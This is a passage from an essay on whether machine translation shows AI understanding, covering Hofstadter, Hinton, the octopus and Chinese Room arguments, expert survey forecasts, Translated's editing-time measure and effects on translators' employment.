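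The passage is a poor test of newer systems because the essay has been on the web since 2018 and prints a good French version just after the English, so they may have trained on it. A new pair of sentences would work better. "On the balcony stood his chair and her chair" needs something like *sa chaise à lui et sa chaise à elle* to show whose chair is whose. "He painted his chair and she painted hers" does not, because *il a peint sa chaise et elle a peint la sienne* already makes the owners clear. A system that had only learned to add *à lui* and *à elle* after "his" and "her" would add them unnecessarily to the second sentence.

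Testers also need to avoid helping the system. In *GPT-4 can catch subtle cross-language translation mistakes*, an informal test, OpenAI's GPT-4 explained a mistake in English by connecting it to an Italian word with two meanings. It gave only weak explanations until it was given a hint to consider the writer's Italian name.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

By 2023, Hofstadter had come to a very different view. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim released that June, he called the belief that everything from systems like ChatGPT is inherently meaningless "a misleading and misled opinion".

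He explained the change with a test of meaning he had long used. In the 1960s he wrote a program that built grammatical sentences out of randomly chosen words. He thought its words had no meaning because they did not correspond to anything in the world. In his view, symbols gain meaning when they correspond to real things consistently over a long time. He now thought chatbots' words did this to a great extent, and said, "I have to start assigning meaning to the symbols that they're using." He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, and that ideas implied thinking and "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the systems were.

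He described the collapse of his core beliefs as "a very traumatic experience" and named better translation as one of the causes, along with programs that beat the best players at chess and Go, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. He also knew that the systems made errors. He had recently seen ChatGPT offer a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1.

His view may have changed more gradually than the two dates suggest. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), a post with extracts from the interview, notes that he had said similar things in private since at least 2014. The 2018 essay also mentions his terror that machines might soon replace human translators.

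His reasoning had changed too. In 2018, he argued partly from how Google Translate worked. Its statistics related words only to other words, so there were no ideas behind the words. The same objection would have applied to a language model trained on text. In 2023, he inferred from the coherence of the systems' output that there must be ideas behind it. This extends the argument from hard sentences to everything the systems could do.

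Hofstadter still did not trust these systems. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning from later that year that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world. His two views are consistent, since a speaker can mean what they say and still be unreliable.

### "That's the only way"

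Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had spoken of "thought vectors" in 2015, has argued that a system must understand text to become really good at predicting the next word, which is how language models learn. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, quotes him as saying that understanding is "the only way" to do it. In his view, people who dismiss chatbots as autocomplete have not thought about what a really good autocomplete would need. Although his claim is about prediction, it extends naturally to translation.

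The argument from hard sentences needs Hinton's claim to rule out every simpler explanation. The tent sentence shows why the claim is plausible. To predict whether *ils* or *elles* comes next in the French version, a model needs some way of telling who would bring a tent back.

How strongly does training push a model to find out? A model usually learns by reducing its average penalty per word:

penalty = −log₂ P(the word that actually comes next)

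If a model cannot tell who returned the tent and gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5, its penalty is 1 bit. A model that works out the answer and gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.99 has a penalty of about 0.01 bits. If one word in 1,000 depends on an inference like this, making every such inference would reduce the average penalty by only about 0.001 bits per word.

That is still a gain, so training favours the inference, but it favours common word sequences far more. Training also rewards anything else that lowers the penalty, including shortcuts such as the word associations that helped models solve Winograd schemas. Hinton's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a model that can no longer improve through shortcuts than for one that is merely fluent.

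The blogger disagrees with Hinton and describes often doing "glorified autocomplete" in research meetings, in the style of a well-trained chatbot. Someone with long experience can produce a suitable remark without much thought, so one apt remark is poor evidence that the speaker has followed the discussion. The example is less effective against Hinton's claim about being *really* good, because an unusual question will probably catch out someone who is speaking without much thought.

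At a conference, according to R&D World, Hinton also made the bolder claim that large language models are "the best model we have of how people understand language". He said he had built a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and that researchers who explained language by symbolic rules "could never make it work". The failure of symbolic rules does not show that people work like language models, since the brain might use some third method. Translation cannot settle this either, because two systems can produce the same French by different means, as the four families of translation system show.

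### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reject Hinton's conclusion for any system that learns from text alone. They set out their position in a 2020 conference paper. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post and a Twitter discussion sometimes called the 2018 Semantics Megathread.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) distinguishes the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which it defines as the relation between the form and what a speaker intends to communicate. The paper argues that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, because speakers' intentions are mostly about things outside language.

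In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns and learns to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can get by with the kind of praise that followed earlier inventions. But when a bear attacks, the islander, who has only some sticks, asks for help making a weapon. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything.

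One reply is that text contains a lot of information about the world. The octopus learns only from two people's conversation, while language models train on a large part of what people have written, including many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. They can easily suggest tying a sharp stone to a stick. The systems that learned to translate without parallel text had already relied on that information.

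This reply refutes the prediction that a system trained on text must fail in an emergency, but not the argument about meaning if one accepts Bender and Koller's definition, because a description of a bear is still text.

Another reply is that many current models also train on images and sound. Their data include more than the form of language, so an argument about form alone does not directly apply to them. Bender and Koller allowed for this possibility in 2020. How much this training helps depends on the data. Pictures may help a model connect "bear" with what a bear looks like, but they do not obviously help with "lend", which is about what people owe each other.

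Translation is a particularly weak test of whether a system connects words with the world, because its input and output are both text. Suppose the octopus taps a second cable, between two French speakers on similar islands. It might match the patterns in the two languages, as the unsupervised systems did, and learn to translate English messages into French. Its translations would be useful to the islanders even if it had never connected "coconut" or *noix de coco* with a coconut. Asking a system to find the coconut in a photograph would test that connection much better.

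### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle made a more general objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), forty years before the octopus thought experiment. He argued that even if a program's answers were perfect, it would not understand anything merely by running.

Searle's argument concerns answering questions, though it is often remembered as being about translation. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, even though the answer isn't in the story. Schank's program could do the same because it contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the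 story, and Searle replied with a thought experiment.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, they call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the rules "the program" and the symbols he returns "answers".
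5. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him English stories and questions, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English. He has everything a computer running the program would have. Searle therefore concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

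To adapt Searle's Chinese room to translation, the rules would have to turn Chinese into a language he does not know, such as Arabic. If they produced English, he could read his own output and find out what the story was about. With Arabic, he would be in much the same position as the operator who punched the cards in 1954 without knowing Russian, but with far better rules.

Searle's argument is compatible with most of the argument from hard sentences. The rules in the room can include facts about restaurants or lending, and someone who follows them can get every new sentence right. Searle rejects only the conclusion that a system understands because it can do what someone who understands can do.

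The best-known objection is the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley. On this view, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do every calculation in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese. Searle reasoned that the system could not understand Chinese either, since it was now only one part of the man.

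Defenders can still argue that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle found this absurd. He argued that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also objected that the reply assumes what it has to prove. He thought that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we might have to say that a stomach understands, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

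Searle's answer is weaker than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A person's heart pumps blood, for example, even though the person cannot pump blood at will. The man's failure to notice any understanding of Chinese shows that he lacks it, but whether the system he has memorized could have it is still in dispute. The systems reply does not show that the system understands Chinese either, but its defenders need only show that it might in order to block Searle's conclusion.

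Searle also considered a robot with a camera and moving limbs, a version of the reply about images and sound. He imagined himself inside it, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the legs. He doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. Training on pictures therefore doesn't weaken Searle's argument, which is that a program could never be enough for understanding, whatever it learns from. It does weaken the octopus argument, because Bender and Koller object to learning from text alone.

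Critics asked Searle how we know that other people understand. He replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. He accepted that if a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it, it would be rational to believe that it had a mind. But he thought we would have no reason to keep believing this once we learned that a program fully explained its behaviour.

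Searle's 1980 paper mainly argued against the idea that running a program could be enough for understanding, whatever the machine is made of. He called the brain a machine that thinks, and thought it an empirical question whether a machine made of other materials could think too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his aim more broadly, as showing that digital computers cannot understand language or think. Hofstadter's 2018 essay dismissed as "facile nonsense" the view that silicon is the wrong stuff for meaning, but that view was not Searle's main argument.

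### Which disputes evidence could settle

Researchers can test whether a system handles new variations of the tent sentence. They can also test whether a shortcut explains its success, although they can only rule out shortcuts one at a time. Another approach is to look inside the system, as researchers did when they replaced one concept with another in a language model and its answer changed to match.

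Evidence could also settle much of the dispute between Hinton and the critics of text-only learning. Researchers could train two models on the same text, train one of them on pictures as well, and compare them on new sentences about which objects fit inside which. If the text-only model did just as well, pictures would not be necessary for that kind of knowledge. Researchers could test Hinton's claim by removing useful word associations from the varied sentences and checking whether models that predict ordinary text better also handle more of those sentences.

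Even after all these experiments, people could still disagree about what counts as understanding. Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power* argues that language models have "the functional equivalent" of understanding, in the form of physical patterns that correspond to concepts, and leaves open whether they experience anything. Someone who uses "understanding" for this functional ability could accept good results on new sentences as strong evidence of it, while someone who requires conscious experience could accept the same results and remain undecided.

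Searle's position makes such evidence irrelevant. If running a program can never be enough for understanding, the odds that a system understands merely by running one are zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. After enough correct translations, an engineer who defines understanding by outputs would conclude that the system understands, but Searle would not. Both could expect the system to translate the next sentence about a tent correctly, so its French could not show which of them was right.

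## Forecasts drawn from translation and how they turned out

A forecast with a date can be checked, even though people may never agree on what understanding is. The forecasting claim, that translation shows how near general machine intelligence is, depends on people being able to predict translation itself, and their record of doing so is mixed. Most of the famous predictions lack a date or a clear test, so scoring them takes some interpretation.

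### Eight predictions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made two of the clearer forecasts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translate while the callers talk. In a 2011 interview with the Huffington Post, he predicted human-level translation by 2029.

The table sets these beside six others. Where the forecaster gave no test or date, the third column supplies a reasonable one.

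| Forecaster | Prediction | What would fulfil it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954 | Computers may convert meaning in important areas of several languages in three to five years | Useful unedited translation in some technical fields by 1959 | Missed: Georgetown's output still needed human correction in 1962 |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No fully automatic high-quality translation in the foreseeable future | No machine equals the average qualified translator for 30 years | Right for 30 years, wrong for some languages and texts by 2025 |
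| ALPAC, 1966 | No useful unedited translation of general scientific text in immediate prospect | None within ten years | Largely right |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Translating telephones in common use by 2009 | Ordinary callers use them for many language pairs | Missed: Skype began a public trial in late 2014 |
| Kurzweil, 2011 | Human-level translation by 2029 | Machines equal professionals in most major languages | Not yet due, but true of some languages and texts |
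| Hinton, 2015 | "Thought vectors" could bring human-like common sense within a decade | Machines handle new everyday situations as people do by 2025 | Partly right |
| Hofstadter, 2018 | Machines that translate admirably are extremely far away | None for several decades | Wrong for many ordinary texts within about seven years |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A system that learns only from text cannot give useful advice about a bear attack | Such systems fail when someone asks | Wrong about the advice, undecided about meaning |

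ALPAC's forecast was the most accurate, partly because it limited its conclusion to one kind of text and the near future. Its least precise word was "useful", since the Air Force kept using machine translation after 1966.

Bar-Hillel's forecast was right if "foreseeable" means ten or thirty years and wrong if it means a century. His stronger claim, that no "imaginable" program could work out what "pen" means in his sentence, has no time limit and is false.

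Dostert and Kurzweil both expected progress too soon, Dostert by decades and Kurzweil, who predicted translating telephones, by several years. Hinton's forecast is hard to score because there is no agreed test of common sense. By 2025, language models could answer many everyday questions that nobody had prepared them for, but in 2026 strong models were still crediting two women with a men's world record.

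Six of the eight forecasts are only about translation. They show how well people predicted progress in translation, but not whether that progress was an early sign of wider abilities. The other two, Hinton's and Bender and Koller's, concern those wider abilities. Famous forecasts are also a biased sample, because people remember the bold ones. Surveys avoid much of this problem by asking many people the same question before anyone knows the answer.

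### What AI researchers expected

In mid-2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 352 replies, which came from 21% of the people contacted. They put each milestone to a random subset of respondents, so the main translation question had only 42 answers. The group repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778.

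Three of the milestones were about translation.

- **Untrained bilingual.** The system translates "about as good as a human who is fluent in both languages" and yet "unskilled at translation". It has to do this for "most types of text" and "most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.
- **Subtitled films.** The system translates speech in a language that is new to it, "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the new language". It may also use the ordinary training data for other languages.
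- **Rosetta stone.** The system translates from "a newly discovered language" into English "as well as a team of human experts". It has "a single other document in both languages", which contains every word it needs, and the language is a difficult one.

A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Respondents thought each milestone had an even chance of being feasible by the date given.

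| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained bilingual | 2023 | 2027 | by 2033 | Very probably |
| Subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | by 2033 | Unclear |
| Rosetta stone | 2036 | 2032 | by 2033 | Not shown |

The dates for 2016 and 2022 are medians that Alexander compiled in *Through a Glass Darkly*. For the first survey, Grace and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave 2024, 2026 and about 2033. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the six tasks that respondents in 2023 expected to take more than ten years, and none is a translation task.

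Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for machines to match an untrained bilingual moved four years later, although machine translation had improved a great deal. Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "five to ten years away", and give much the same answer whenever someone asks. The median shift across all the milestones was three years, halfway between the six years expected if everyone did this and the zero expected if everyone predicted a fixed year and had no new evidence.

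Some answers suggest that respondents had not followed the field closely. In 2022 they expected that it would take until 2027 for an AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but a program had already reached that standard in 2019.

After ChatGPT appeared, the forecast dates for translation moved earlier again. The journal version of the survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who were asked to name a year for a given probability. With the most extreme answers left out, the average date for each translation milestone was about two and a half years earlier in 2023. Only the change for subtitled films was statistically significant.

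In 2016, respondents expected machines to reach the untrained-bilingual milestone in about eight years but to beat people at every task in 45, so they evidently did not think that this level of translation needs general intelligence. By 2022, their translation date had moved later while their date for machines that beat people at everything had moved from 2061 to 2060, so as a group they were not using translation as a bellwether.

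### Which human, and which text?

WMT's annual results are the best evidence that machines now translate better than untrained bilinguals. In 2025, human translations from agencies ranked below the top group for most language pairs, including English to Czech and English to Chinese, and an untrained bilingual would rarely do better than an agency. The evidence is indirect because WMT does not hire untrained bilinguals for comparison, but it would be surprising if they beat the best machines on most texts in most popular languages.

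The date is less certain. Alexander judged the milestone unmet in early 2023. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a post from the research group Rethink Priorities, also graded it unmet as of that February. If machines reached it by 2025, the 2016 median forecast was a little early and the 2022 median was too late.

The milestone about films is untested and ambiguous. If the films are in English with subtitles in the new language, the system gets translations but no speech in that language. If both the films and the subtitles are in the new language, it gets speech and matching text but no translations. The unsupervised systems of 2017 suggest that a laboratory could manage the second version for a language similar to a well-known one. It is difficult to say firmly that the milestone is not feasible, because feasibility depends on what a laboratory could do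 if it tried.

The nearest evidence on the Rosetta stone milestone is the Kalamang benchmark, on which Gemini 1.5 Pro narrowly beat a person who had studied the same book. But the model had a grammar and a word list, and the person was a beginner, whereas the milestone allows only one bilingual document and calls for comparison with a team of experts.

Even the surveyors' own summaries overstated the translation forecast. Respondents had only estimated when a machine would be about as good as someone with no skill at translating. But the abstract of the 2017 paper lists translating languages by 2024 among the activities in which AI would "outperform humans", and a caption describes the milestones in one chart, including this one, as matching or surpassing expert or professional performance. Readers would probably judge the forecast wrong from the abstract but nearly right from the survey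 question.

| Standard | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| As good as an untrained bilingual, for most texts in popular languages | Very probably |
| As good as an average qualified translator, for some languages and texts | Yes |
| As good as a qualified translator in every language | No: the human translation into Icelandic was far ahead in 2025 |
| Good enough to publish without anyone checking it | Not reliably |

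Forecasts are hard to use when the question doesn't define the standard to be met. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes a 2019 question about "human-level translation". Nine people answered one version of it, and their estimates of the time until it had a 50% chance of being achieved ranged from one year to 200, with a median of ten.

One judgement can also noticeably change a forecaster's score. Rethink Priorities used the Brier score, which for each event is

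(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The experts averaged 0.21 over the 32 milestones. The grader credited them with a 10% forecast for the untrained bilingual by early 2023 and judged the milestone unmet, which gives (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Had the grader judged it met, the score would have been (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. That alone would have raised the average by 0.8 ÷ 32 = 0.025, taking it more than halfway to the score of someone who always gives 50%.

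### Seconds per word

In December 2022 the Italian translation company Translated announced that it had used trends in machine translation to measure how fast AI was approaching the "singularity". MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022) reports that the company defined the singularity as the point at which AI equals human intelligence.

The measure is called Time to Edit. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes it as the time that top professional translators take to check and correct a machine's suggestion:

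time to edit = seconds spent on a segment ÷ words in the source segment

The company settled on this method in 2011 and drew on two billion edits. According to The Next Web (2023), the average editing time fell almost linearly, from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023. The company's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, expected it to reach 1 second in about five years. At that point, editing a machine's translation would take no longer than editing a top professional's.

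A fall of 1.5 seconds in seven years is about 0.21 seconds a year, and at that rate losing one more second would take 4.7 years. The same start and end figures also fit a steady decline of about 8% a year, which would take almost nine years to get from 2 seconds to 1. The figures for the years in between fit the straight line better, but it cannot continue for long, because it would reach zero in the early 2030s and an editor who reads 240 words a minute needs a quarter of a second per word just to read the translation.

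Time to Edit has advantages as a measure of translation because it comes from paid work on many kinds of text, doesn't depend on a reference translation, and measures something customers care about. But the average can fall for reasons other than better translation, such as better editing software, more practised editors or easier texts. Rare, hard sentences also have little effect on it. If one sentence in 100 takes ten times as long to edit as the others, bringing it down to the same time as the rest would lower the average by only about 8%.

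The larger problem is the step from editing time to intelligence. The trend line could date general intelligence only if a machine that translates this well could also do everything else, or if other abilities improved on a known schedule alongside translation. The company's figures cannot show either, because they cover only translation. The editing times from 2015 to 2022 could have been exactly the same if AI had been going to prove its first famous conjecture in 2060, as many experts might have guessed in 2016, instead of 2026. The line is therefore almost no evidence for one date over the other, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

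Translated sells translation, so it also had a commercial interest in the result. The same announcement predicted about ten times as many requests for professional translation and at least 100 times as much demand for machine translation. This does not make the measurements wrong, but it gave the company a reason to use the word "singularity" for a chart of editing times. MultiLingual pointed out that Trombetti's "language singularity" was much narrower than the usual meaning of "singularity", since it required only translations that need no editing. Under that definition the forecast is reasonable, but it has almost nothing to do with general intelligence.

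### Mathematics arrived early

Experts in 2016 expected machines to master translation long before mathematics, although translation should have been among the last abilities to arrive if it needed all of human intelligence. Their combined forecast was that machines would translate as well as an untrained bilingual person in eight years, match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 34 and routinely prove publishable theorems in about 43. Experts in 2023 still thought publishable theorems were 22 years away, and that solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away.

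The second of those took three years. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. A month earlier, strong models had still failed most of the short texts in the Last Translation Benchmark's main evaluation.

The experts were right that ordinary translation would come first, but the mathematics followed after a few years, not 35. Nobody could have predicted that date from 2023 translation scores alone.

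Comparing the proof of the conjecture with the nurse examples exaggerates the contrast, however, because the proof was selected as a success and the benchmark is made up of selected failures. A fair comparison would need failure rates on ordinary problems in both fields. The models that proved the conjecture may also be stronger than those that mistranslated the nurse examples.

Part of the difference may be that proofs are easier to check than translations. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so a model can make many attempts in training and learn from the ones that work. No program can similarly verify that a Czech noun fits two nurses who hold a men's record. If this is right, the order in which abilities arrive depends partly on how easily someone can check the results, and it poorly matches how much understanding people think each ability requires.

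Experts have not been good at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks either. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks and which ones it actually mastered. Both surveys expected the video game Angry Birds to be among the first, but AI still hadn't mastered it when he wrote. The 2016 panel did somewhat better. When Rethink Priorities shuffled the panel's dates at random among the milestones, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31, so the original order was better than a random one.

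### Did better translation replace translators?

Another common forecast is that machines will replace translators once they translate as well as people do. Llanos-Paredes and Frey tested the effect of machine translation on jobs across 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Translator employment did worse in places where more people used Google Translate. The result held when they used an instrumental variable, a method that relies only on differences in use that should be otherwise unrelated to translators' jobs.

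Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports economists' estimate of about 28,000 fewer positions. Their study measures slower job growth, so most of these are jobs that employers never created. The economists' VoxEU column, *Lost in translation* (2025), adds that better machine translation also reduced demand for foreign language skills in other occupations.

Machine translation seems to have begun replacing human translators before it was as good as they were. In 2010 Google Translate was a statistical system, years away from any claim to match a human translator. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds that growth in the number of American translators and interpreters nearly stopped around that year, and that their pay began to fall relative to the average. For many customers, a free translation that conveyed the main points was apparently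 enough.

*Not lost in translation*, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, reported in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not reduced the number of vacancies. This looks more reassuring than the American finding, but the two are compatible, because vacancies can hold steady and still be fewer than they would have been without the apps. The data also end before ChatGPT was released.

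The Financial Times reports that the number of translators has fallen more recently, as newer AI products have spread. That supports the direction of the replacement forecast and counts somewhat against Translated's hope of ten times as much professional work, although fewer translators could handle more requests by editing machine output. But employment can't be inferred from quality scores alone. It fell behind while machines were clearly worse than people, and translators are still working now that the best machines sometimes rank higher. Employment also depends on price and on whether somebody has to take responsibility for a mistake in a contract or a dose.

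### The same mistakes in both directions

Dostert wrongly judged the whole task by sentences that his system could already handle, and sceptics have made a similar error by judging it by hard ones. Bar-Hillel had no count of how often sentences like the one about the pen occurred, and Hofstadter chose literary passages on which Google Translate was bound to struggle. Both found real weaknesses, but neither could tell from them how well a machine would translate the average document.

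Sceptics have more often mistaken the limit of one method for a limit of machines. Bar-Hillel was thinking of hand-written knowledge, Wilks of three-word statistics and Hofstadter of Google Translate as it was in 2018. Each was a good critic of the systems he had examined, but the forecasts failed because they also covered systems that did not exist yet.

Hinton avoided this error in 2015 by reasoning from what networks were learning to do with sentences. He said little about how good the translations were. What the networks were learning was the better clue, since work on such networks led to the Transformer in 2017.

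Enthusiasts and sceptics have also both changed the task after seeing a result, which only protects a forecast from failing unless evidence justifies the change. Enthusiasts replaced "about as good as" an unskilled bilingual with "outperform humans", and called a fall in editing time a singularity. Sceptics treated the Winograd schemas as a test of common sense until programs passed them. They had some justification for the change, because Kocijan, Davis and colleagues could point to word associations that gave answers away.

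The label "AI-complete" is the clearest case. Anyone who applied it to translating ordinary documents was predicting that a machine that could translate them well could also do everything else a person can. Machines now translate such documents well in several languages. Anyone who used the label must therefore either accept that general intelligence has arrived or withdraw the label, which is reasonable but means admitting that the forecast was wrong.
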